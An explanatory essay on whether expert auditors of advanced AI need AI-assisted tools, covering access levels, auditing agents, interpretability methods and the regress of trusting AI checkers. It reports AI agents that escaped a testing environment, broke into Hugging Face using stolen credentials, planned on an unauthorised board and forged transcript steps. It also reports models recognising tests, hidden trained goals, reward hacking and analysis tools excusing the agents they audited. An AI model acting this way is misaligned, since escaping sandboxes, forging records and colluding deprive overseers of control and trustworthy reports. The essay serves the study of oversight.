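# Whether Expert Auditors of Superhuman AI Must Rely on AI-Assisted Auditing Tools

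## What an AI audit is and when a system exceeds its auditor

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, to test a stated claim against evidence. The claim might be that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a chatbot cannot help anyone build a weapon. Most people with a stake in the answer cannot check it themselves, so they rely on specialists, much as shareholders rely on accountants to check a company's books. But AI systems now do some things better than any specialist, and researchers disagree about whether expert auditors need AI tools to keep up and whether they should trust those tools.

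An Austrian dispute shows why people delegate the work. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the company gave her information that contradicted it, describing her credit standing as very good. The Vienna court handling the case thought that only an expert could determine what the company had to disclose, so it appointed one. The expert asked for her personal data, the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

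In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a right to contest an automated decision falls short of its purpose if the person cannot understand the reasons for the decision. Giving them a complex formula does not count as an explanation. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see (Court of Justice press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

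The customer had trouble getting an answer because the material was both hard to understand and secret. Proposals to audit the largest AI companies respond to the same two obstacles. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information cannot solve the problem, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It defines frontier AI auditing as work in which an independent outsider uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously check frontier AI developers' claims about safety and security, and to measure their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. On this definition, a company that tests its own model is not auditing it, and neither is an academic who probes a public chatbot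 from outside, although many researchers also call the academic's work an audit.

### Five kinds of claim

Apollo Research, in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, sorts audits by the part of the process they examine: the system itself, the design of its training, its deployment, its security, and the institutions around it. Sorting audits by the claim they test is more useful for judging whether people can keep up with the systems they audit, because different claims require different kinds of evidence.

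The most familiar kind of audit compares a model's outcomes across groups. The auditor gives the model cases from two groups and measures the gap between its average predictions for each. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this kind of audit on 1,650 small models. More test cases, and a larger network to estimate the gap from them, helped much more than access to the models' inner workings. That makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

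Claims about dangerous capabilities are usually negative, which makes them harder to check. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who, in three weeks of testing, found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a report is a clearance, and its worth depends on how good the search was. If the auditor had instead reported a finding, an actual instance of bad behaviour, others could have inspected it.

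Auditors have reason to doubt a model's answers if it may have hidden aims. A developer may claim that its model pursues only the intended objective, but a model with another objective might behave well whenever it detected a test. Researchers study this problem through auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In one game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the model's weights (the numerical values learned in training) and its training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

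An audit can also test whether a particular piece of reasoning is correct. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the rigorous sense. A computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question for the committee was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. At first, OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues had said three weeks earlier that much of the labour lay in comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

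Claims about the developer's own practices require another kind of evidence. To confirm that staff followed the release procedure before a launch, an auditor reads decision records and interviews people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because people can mistake a correct conclusion about one model for a verdict on the developer. The company may run a riskier model internally, or attach new tools to the audited model a week after the audit.

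### What the auditor may see

Auditors describe their access in terms borrowed from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main forms of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own queries | Test sets; hand-written attempts to provoke bad outputs |
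| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity, with permission to train it further | Study of internal mechanisms; stronger automated attacks; further training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision; better-aimed tests |

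Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. They also observe that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, which is largely why companies resist granting it. Casper and colleagues do not dispute this minimum, but they object that auditors have mostly been limited to it. A model accepts too many possible inputs for queries to cover, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

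How much an auditor's access matters depends on the claim being audited. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries the audit used. Results were more mixed for detecting lies told by language models. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the model's internal activity scored 0.90, while one trained on only 100 transcripts with access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. Both were tested on the kind of lies they had trained on. On other kinds, even detectors with full access and all the data averaged 0.67.

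Auditors also have little time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as separate things. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues combine all of this into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, mostly through queries, and accepts much of what the company says without checking it. The second takes months and adds a partial view inside the model and interviews across the company. The third is a multiyear engagement with full access, and the fourth is continuous verification that could catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third and fourth levels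 not yet feasible.

Real investigations can give auditors far less time and access than they would want. When OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they worked through seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Auditors working under such limits can fail for reasons unrelated to the system's capabilities. Better tools might have helped the researchers learn more in six days, but could not have expanded the agreed list of questions.

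### Volume and depth

Even when auditors have adequate access to a system, it can exceed them in two ways. It may produce more material than people can read in the time available (superhuman in volume), or experts may be unable to follow its reasoning even with ample time (superhuman in depth).

A project in October 2026 produced a proof that is hard for people to audit almost entirely because of its length. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that about 100 mathematicians had proved over roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom, reports that dozens of AI agents under Axiom's direction rewrote the proof in 24 days as about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need about 41 years to read it, without a day off. But people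 had already proved the theorem, and fifty readers could in principle get through the code in under a year. Adding readers would not help if the proof contained a step that no expert could follow.

Volume is also the problem in auditing how AI agents behave. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Semafor, 2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and had a solution to a famous open problem about them within 88 hours. That could be up to 880,000 agent-hours of activity. A proof checker, a small conventional program that confirms each step of a formal proof, can check the mathematics, but it cannot detect whether any of the agents did something it should not have.

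The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until November 2026, looks like a case of both volume and depth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as around 17 million lines of Lean (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics declared full confidence in the proof. Sutherland (2026) ran several independently written checkers over the whole proof, which was about 61 gigabytes once exported, and the fastest accepted it in a little over three minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). No human had read it through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

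It is too early to call this depth in the strict sense, because mathematicians had had the proof for only a few days. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge himself bets most of the material is unnecessary. Somebody may cut it down to a proof that people can follow, which would mean the obstacle was volume. The literature mostly treats depth in the strict sense as a future problem. Brundage and colleagues expect systems in which several models work together on problems whose solutions people struggle to understand, even when they can read the models' written reasoning.

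Present systems do not exceed people at everything, even within mathematics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 and has since had to withdraw three of them, none with Lean code, because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Yang–Mills submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. Alpöge said he could not produce a readable account of his proof. The Austrian credit score baffled the customer but apparently not the expert, who knew exactly what to ask for.

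The skill of the target model, the system under audit, is therefore a poor guide to how hard the audit will be. A model that proves theorems no human could prove may also score loan applications, and an auditor can measure its fairness gap with the same statistics used for a much weaker model. The audit becomes difficult when the claim being tested concerns work that people cannot read or follow, or when the model is capable enough to mislead the auditor.

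### What "must" could mean

The claim that auditors must rely on AI tools is about the unaided auditor, an expert who uses ordinary software and statistics but no AI model to search, read or judge. It could mean at least three things.

Saying that a system exceeds its auditor could mean that the unaided auditor cannot finish in time. The volume of material to review supports this reading, but that support depends partly on budgets and deadlines. It would be weaker if a regulator allowed two years instead of a week, or paid for fifty auditors instead of three.

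It could mean that the unaided auditor cannot know whether the claim is true, however long the audit lasts. This is a much stronger thesis, and examples of incomprehensible output do not establish it on their own. Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof, but the programs that confirmed it step by step exercise no AI judgement. (Sutherland did use an AI coding agent to run them, but he published the files and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks by hand.)

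Or it could mean that a competent professional would be negligent not to use the tools. This might be true even when the auditor could do the job without them. An accountant who adds up ledgers by hand may get every sum right, but the client would still have grounds for complaint if a spreadsheet would have caught a fraud that the accountant missed. It is unclear whether AI tools have reached that point in auditing, partly because the profession has no agreed benchmark. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's open problems. Brundage and colleagues call the standards of care for deploying frontier AI unsettled, so a company that adopts a system in good faith today could later be found negligent.

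On any of these readings, needing a tool is not evidence that the tool works. An auditor could need a tool, find it unreliable, and have to report that nobody can currently test the claim.

There are three main positions in the debate. Supporters of AI-assisted auditing hold that experts need AI models to run tests, read transcripts and look for errors, and that this help can restore their advantage over the systems they examine. Sceptics answer that this only shifts trust to the tools, which somebody must then vouch for and whose mistakes may be as hard to detect as the target model's. Others would base audits on claims that people or simple conventional programs can check, and would require developers to supply their evidence in that form.

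## The case that auditors need AI tools and can regain their edge with them

Supporters of AI-assisted auditing accept that nobody can read everything a large AI system produces, but argue that an auditor doesn't have to. Judging work takes less effort than producing it, and even less with an assistant that points to the relevant passage. Once people have an assistant they trust, it can help them examine a more capable one, which can then help them examine the next. If this holds, an expert with good tools can keep up with systems that would overwhelm the expert alone.

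Much of this argument comes from *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), which Jan Leike wrote while working at OpenAI on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Leike was writing about training, in which people's judgements of a model's work shape what it learns, so a wrong judgement teaches the model to repeat a mistake. Auditors make the same kind of judgement, and a wrong one can lead them to clear a model that should have failed.

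### More than people can read

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left an enormous record. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that it included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up without permission. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

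The outside investigators, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to do much of the reading. They had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million, and they spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. Hall and Thompson write that it "seems inescapable" that models will have to oversee other models, but they don't think today's models are ready for every such job. In their tests, AI auditors were useful for estimating how common bad behaviour was, but unsuitable for work that required catching nearly every case.

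An unaided auditor could read a sample instead. Reading 100 of the 1,300 transcripts would give a reasonable estimate of how often the agents did something common. But if the crucial act appeared in only one transcript, the auditor would have a one-in-thirteen chance of reading it. An AI model can read every transcript, although it may misread the one that matters.

Routine audits also have too few people to read the material. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) warns that alignment audits, which look for hidden goals, flattery and other unwanted tendencies, take a lot of researchers' time. As AI development speeds up, there are more models to audit and more to check in each, and unassisted people may fall behind. Hiring more auditors would help, but less so when AI agents produce the material, because a company can start another thousand agents much faster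 than it can train one auditor.

### Why an assistant would help

Leike's central premise is that evaluation is easier than generation. His examples are football fans, who can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers, who can compare smartphones without being able to build one. He admits exceptions, especially when someone has designed the work to mislead. Whether the premise holds for AI audits is also disputed.

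If it does hold, auditors can have an advantage without being smarter than the target model. Suppose a model has written a long program and the auditor's assistant is no more capable than that model. The assistant only has to find one mistake in a program that the model had to get entirely right, and the auditor only has to decide whether the assistant is right about the mistake. This is why Leike thinks people with assistance can stay ahead of "similarly smart" AI systems. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says that developers can pay people for the answers they need for now, but that this will eventually stop working. He knows of two broad responses, one of which is to train AI systems to help with the supervision.

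Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using a checker model that points out errors in another model's work to a person. People looked for flaws in short written answers, mostly summaries, with and without the model's critiques. According to Leike, the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. People took about as long with the critiques as without them.

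The details are less impressive than the headline figure. Minor flaws accounted for the largest part of the gain, although people also found more major and critical ones. The critiques helped much more with omissions than with inaccuracies, though an auditor would usually care more about inaccuracies. People edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used, either because the critiques were good or because people accepted them without much thought. People could also do the task unaided, and Leike wondered whether the workers hadn't been very careful. If so, the model had mostly made up for lapses of attention. That would still be valuable to an auditor with 1,300 transcripts to read, but it's weak evidence about work that experts can't follow.

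OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. To train it, people inserted bugs into code and then described them, so OpenAI knew what a good critique should contain. Leike had recommended a similar method for measuring assistance, in which researchers deliberately make an answer worse and then test how quickly and accurately people notice with different kinds of help.

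Checkers are attractive to auditors because a person can act on what a checker flags without trusting it. If a checker marks line 212 as a security hole, the auditor can look at that line, and a false alarm wastes some time. The danger is in the errors that the checker doesn't flag, which it may be able to detect.

Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well its written critiques identified the flaws. A large gap would suggest that the model had information about the flaws that its critiques left out. Leike calls the gap they found surprisingly small and adds that OpenAI later struggled to produce a clean example of the problem in toy tasks or in code. But the gap didn't shrink as models got bigger, which he found worrying. These findings concern models from 2022, which were far weaker than the ones auditors now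 have to examine.

Leike also considers a model that has a reliable hunch but can't justify it. For example, a model might write a program that works only if a certain number is prime, but be unable to offer evidence that it is. The assistant can point out that the evidence is missing without working out whether the number is prime. The person then rejects the program, whether the hunch was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. An auditor could likewise refuse to clear any claim that comes without evidence people can assess. This is safe but potentially wasteful, since it means rejecting some systems that are fine. Leike accepts this drawback, and thinks people might have to do some such tasks themselves even though the models could do them well.

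### From one assistant to the next

An assistant that helps people judge today's AI systems may not be good enough to help them judge future ones. Leike proposes recursive reward modelling, a training method in which people use AI assistants to judge AI work, including the work of the assistants. People begin with tasks they can judge directly, such as whether a model has correctly identified one error in a paragraph. They then use the resulting assistant to judge something harder, and train a better assistant on those judgements. In principle, anyone who doubts a verdict on a harder task can have people evaluate each piece of assistance behind it separately and work back up to the verdict.

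Leike thinks this has to work only until people can supervise AI systems that do alignment research themselves. OpenAI built a team around the plan the following year. As Leike explained in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. According to Leike's essay, the most urgent task for such a researcher would be to make its successor more aligned than itself.

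The first of these systems wouldn't have to be perfectly trustworthy, and his reasons apply well to auditing tools. The system can do a narrow job without an internet connection, lasting memory or long-term goals. It doesn't have to report every flaw, as long as people have another way to find the ones it leaves out. An assistant that reads transcripts fits this description better than most AI products. It also doesn't have to compete in a market, so its owners can accept a slower, more expensive version if it is safer.

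Leike is optimistic, but with many caveats. He expects models to learn at some point to fool the people who evaluate them. Automated alignment research would need especially close scrutiny because it would influence how developers build the next generation of models, which could give AI systems a route to power. Each new system would need its own clearance, and favourable results from an earlier one wouldn't shift the burden of proof. AI systems weren't yet smarter than people when he was writing, so he thought "we're not facing the real problems yet".

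### How auditing agents run their tests

Since then, the tools have gone well beyond commenting on finished work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. A run begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of what the human auditor wants to explore. For example, the auditor might want to know whether the target model, working as a company's bookkeeper, will hide a fraud if a manager tells it to.

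An auditing agent turns this into a scenario. It writes the bookkeeper's job instructions, plays the manager, and makes up a result whenever the target tries to use a tool. If the target asks to open the accounts, for example, the agent invents a page of them. If the target refuses to hide the fraud, the agent can add pressure or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

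A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it on qualities such as whether the target deceived anyone or cooperated with something harmful. Petri can repeat the process for many seed instructions and summarize the scores, so the human auditor can see which transcripts to read first. The auditor now chooses the situations and checks the worst results instead of writing and conducting every conversation.

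All of this depends on the target treating the situation as real. In Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more convincing and added 70 new ones. In March its researchers proposed measuring how easily Petri's transcripts could be told apart from records of real use, and studied whether giving the auditing agent resources from a real deployment helped.

For its audit of the Claude 4 models, Anthropic built a similar agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found, among other things, what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. A broad search like this turns up many transcripts that are only potentially concerning, and a person still has to review them. Once auditors know which behaviour to look for, they can use another agent. Given a description of, say, sycophancy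 (telling people what they want to hear), it designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model does this, then analyses the results. Most of its failures involved a small set of subtle or rare behaviours.

Anthropic's investigator agent can talk to the target model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity instead of its outputs. In one investigation, the agent found signs in the target's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often. It tested this by prompting the target, which behaved as predicted. The habit was a clue to a goal that Anthropic had trained the model to keep secret.

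The agent's main weakness was that it tended to fixate on its first ideas. To counter this, Anthropic ran many copies separately and had another layer of the system combine their findings, which roughly tripled the success rate. Human teams could try this too, but few organisations could afford to put dozens of teams on one model.

Agents also let researchers test auditing methods properly. Human experts can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and Anthropic thinks it nearly impossible to recruit enough of them for meaningful statistics. An agent can start the same game from scratch a hundred times, so researchers can test a tool by providing it in half of the runs and comparing the results. This is one of the better arguments for AI auditors, since nobody has a comparable record of how often human auditors miss things. But Anthropic's agents sometimes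 lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps them may not help a human expert. The flaws that researchers plant may also differ from those that arise by accident.

### Reading a model's internal activity

An auditor who reads transcripts learns only what the model wrote. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called an activation, that changes from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

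Studying a model's individual units, or neurons, one at a time went badly at first because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable concept, such as the Russian language. A person or another AI model must then work out what an entry means from the texts that activate it most strongly. The auditor won't see concepts that have no entry in the dictionary.

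In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire says he thinks the field made a mistake here. He attributes the apparent difficulty of interpreting neurons to faults in the early image models and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements in design, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the layer that had looked worst are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it's right, auditors could study the network itself without relying on a second one to decode it.

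Some tools are simpler still. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the Jacobian lens, which applies a fixed mathematical transformation at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The new version more reliably picked up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic also reported in 2024 that probes, a basic interpretability technique, could detect when models with hidden triggers were about to behave dangerously. A simple probe is closer to a statistical test than to an AI assistant, and an unaided auditor with full access to the model could use one, so the need to look inside a model doesn't by itself prove that the auditor needs another AI model.

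The case for AI help is stronger when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary English questions about a model's activations, so the auditor can ask whether the target is concealing an instruction without first building a detector for concealment. But to train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know. For instance, they might hide an instruction in the target's prompt and train the oracle to identify it from the activations. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the answer and has to hope that the oracle's skill carries over.

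Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a model to describe activations without known answers. They use two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and is trained to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstruction. The idea is that a good reconstruction is possible only if the description contains a lot of information about the activation.

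The researchers measure success on a scale where 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. But a high score doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of text, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

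One experiment tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. The model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it already planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the model tended to end the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The other attempts failed either because the descriptions capture only part of the plan or because the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

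The tool has also been useful in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user being a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to a batch of faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions were only a lead, but the researchers could check the data themselves, which is how Leike argues an assistant should work.

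It's harder to check descriptions of what a model has noticed but not mentioned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions contained signs that Claude had recognised the test, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users. An auditor could not have found these signs by reading the transcripts, because they weren't in the text.

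Nobody can directly observe whether the model had recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the tool indirectly by rewriting the tests to be more realistic. Signs of recognition became less common, as they should if the tool is measuring something real. In an auditing game, agents that had the tool but not the training data uncovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

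The descriptions are often wrong in their details. In the couplet experiment, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Errors like this are easy to catch by checking the original, but a false description of the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation it reads. In May 2026 Anthropic considered it impractical to run on every word of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

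Some leading teams have scaled back their ambition to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that directly affect safety. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

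One reason for the hurry is that transcripts are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have attacked real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what a model was representing internally when it acted. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), many ways of monitoring AI systems are new, their effectiveness is poorly understood, and some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

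Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods for translating a model's internal activity into text, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

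## The case that AI tools only move the trust

Suppose an auditor gives an AI tool 1,300 transcripts that nobody has time to read, and the tool returns a two-page report clearing the system. Sceptics of AI-assisted auditing think she has learned less than it seems, because she started with a system whose work she couldn't check and now also has a report she can't check. Any good grounds she has for believing the report must come from outside it.

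The argument is hardest to answer as a dilemma about how capable the tool is:

1. A tool as capable as the target model is open to the same doubts as the target.
2. A target model can outmatch a tool that is weaker than itself.
3. A person who cannot check the tool's output must therefore trust one or the other.

An auditor has to trust her AI tool if it is as capable as the model she is auditing, and if the tool is weaker, she has to trust the model not to have exploited it. Either way, the audit depends on an AI system that nobody has shown to be trustworthy.

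There are reasons to doubt an equally capable tool even if it isn't colluding with the model it audits. Developers train their strongest models in similar ways, and the tool may even be the model under suspicion. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames much of the bad behaviour of current models on the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check, which can reward a model for seeming to succeed. Models often seem barely to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual work and writing. Writing an audit report is that kind of task, so the tool might produce a plausible but shallow report without intending to protect the other model.

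An auditor could choose an older, weaker tool because it is less able to scheme, but the target may then be able to fool it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried something similar. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they got their answers, so they extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete them. They were wrong about the check, but about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained forged steps, where the agent had run a different command from the one on the record. All the forgeries were small, but a judge model that relied on those passages would have been misled about what the agent did.

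### Who audits the auditing tool

The auditor could use a second tool to check the first, but she would then need a reason to trust the second, and the same is true of every tool she adds after that. The regress stops only when she reaches something she can trust on other grounds.

An auditor who uses an AI tool has few possible grounds for trusting its findings. One is her own judgement, if the tool cites a line in a transcript that she can open and read, and if auditors who rely on tools keep the skill to do this. Another is a proof checker or similar program that experts can inspect themselves. A third is the tool's record on cases with known answers. Without any of these, she has to take someone's word for it, perhaps the developer's, which the audit was meant to avoid.

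Leike's plan ends the regress with people, who judge the easiest tasks themselves. The sceptic worries about the steps after that, because at each one people and a weaker assistant have to supervise something stronger. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 60%. In practice the failures might not be independent, since an assistant could pass a blind spot on to the next one it helps to train. Leike's provision for rechecking doubtful verdicts is a real safeguard, but somebody must first suspect that a verdict is wrong.

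### Whether the tools improve as fast as the targets

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that better models will improve auditing enough to keep up with the systems being audited. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote in August 2026 that the difficulty of understanding incidents and overseeing agents "appears to be growing faster" than the help from more capable AI. In his view, models' ability to pursue large, misaligned objectives is improving faster than people's ability to understand what the models are doing. If he is right, auditors will fall further behind even as their tools improve.

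Greenblatt's pessimism comes from using the tools. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but their reports often missed key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. A single agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to set out their evidence, but still didn't discover parts of the story they now consider key until almost the end.

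Greenblatt also thinks this case was easier than future ones will be, because it had four advantages that he doesn't expect to last. The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, whereas future models may do most or all of their reasoning in activations, which people can't simply read. The agents produced a vast amount of activity, but less than a team of agents running an entire company would. They weren't generally much more capable than people. And the investigators had no strong reason to think that their own AI tools would sabotage the work.

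Losing the last condition would do the most damage. If an auditor has more material to review, she can buy more computing power, and if the reasoning is hidden, she can try interpretability tools. But both remedies rely on more AI, so both are in doubt if she suspects the tools themselves.

Greenblatt has little evidence for his comparison of growth rates, however. He measured neither rate, and one incident can show how hard oversight is now but not how fast it is getting harder. Some of the difficulty also came from incomplete data. The investigators' understanding changed greatly on their last visit, when they received a much more complete dataset, so better access at the start would have helped regardless of the quality of their tools. They still worked out the overall story and got what he considers a pretty good picture of how the agents reasoned about deception and about helping one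 another. His forecast that readable reasoning will disappear has some independent support, since Anthropic has reported that its newest model solves more problems without writing out its reasoning.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, also expects current methods to stop being enough. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the introduction to a podcast interview, he thinks better graders and fixes for models that game their training will help for the next few generations. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. A sceptic would say that this transfers trust to AI, just as auditing tools do, but on a much larger scale.

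### Tools that side with the agents they investigate

Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, takes the investigation as a warning about a common answer to fears of a rogue AI, that humanity will have plenty of AI on its own side. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* argues that this idea has now had a real-world test and "came up short".

Albergotti's main evidence is that the analysis agents sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating and gave overly charitable accounts of them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials as part of an attempt to fool Hugging Face. The first AI analyst did not clearly identify this as malicious. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". This was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the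 attack. Albergotti compares this to going easy on a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

The example illustrates the regress well because the second tool made the first one's mistake worse. It also shows that a tool can favour the target without any apparent stake in the outcome. But the investigators caught the mistake, and anyone who knew what "the board" meant could see what was wrong with it. Similar mistakes may have gone unnoticed elsewhere in the transcripts, which is more worrying, and we can't estimate how many from one anecdote.

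Albergotti's conclusion is milder than his headline. He thinks society has invested far too little in tools for monitoring powerful AI, and that these tools may need government-sized investment soon. He guesses that the incident will seem quaint within a year, and hopes the tools will be much better by then. Someone who fully accepted the dilemma would be less hopeful that more money would help, because a more capable tool is open to the same doubts as a more capable target.

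### Yudkowsky and Irving

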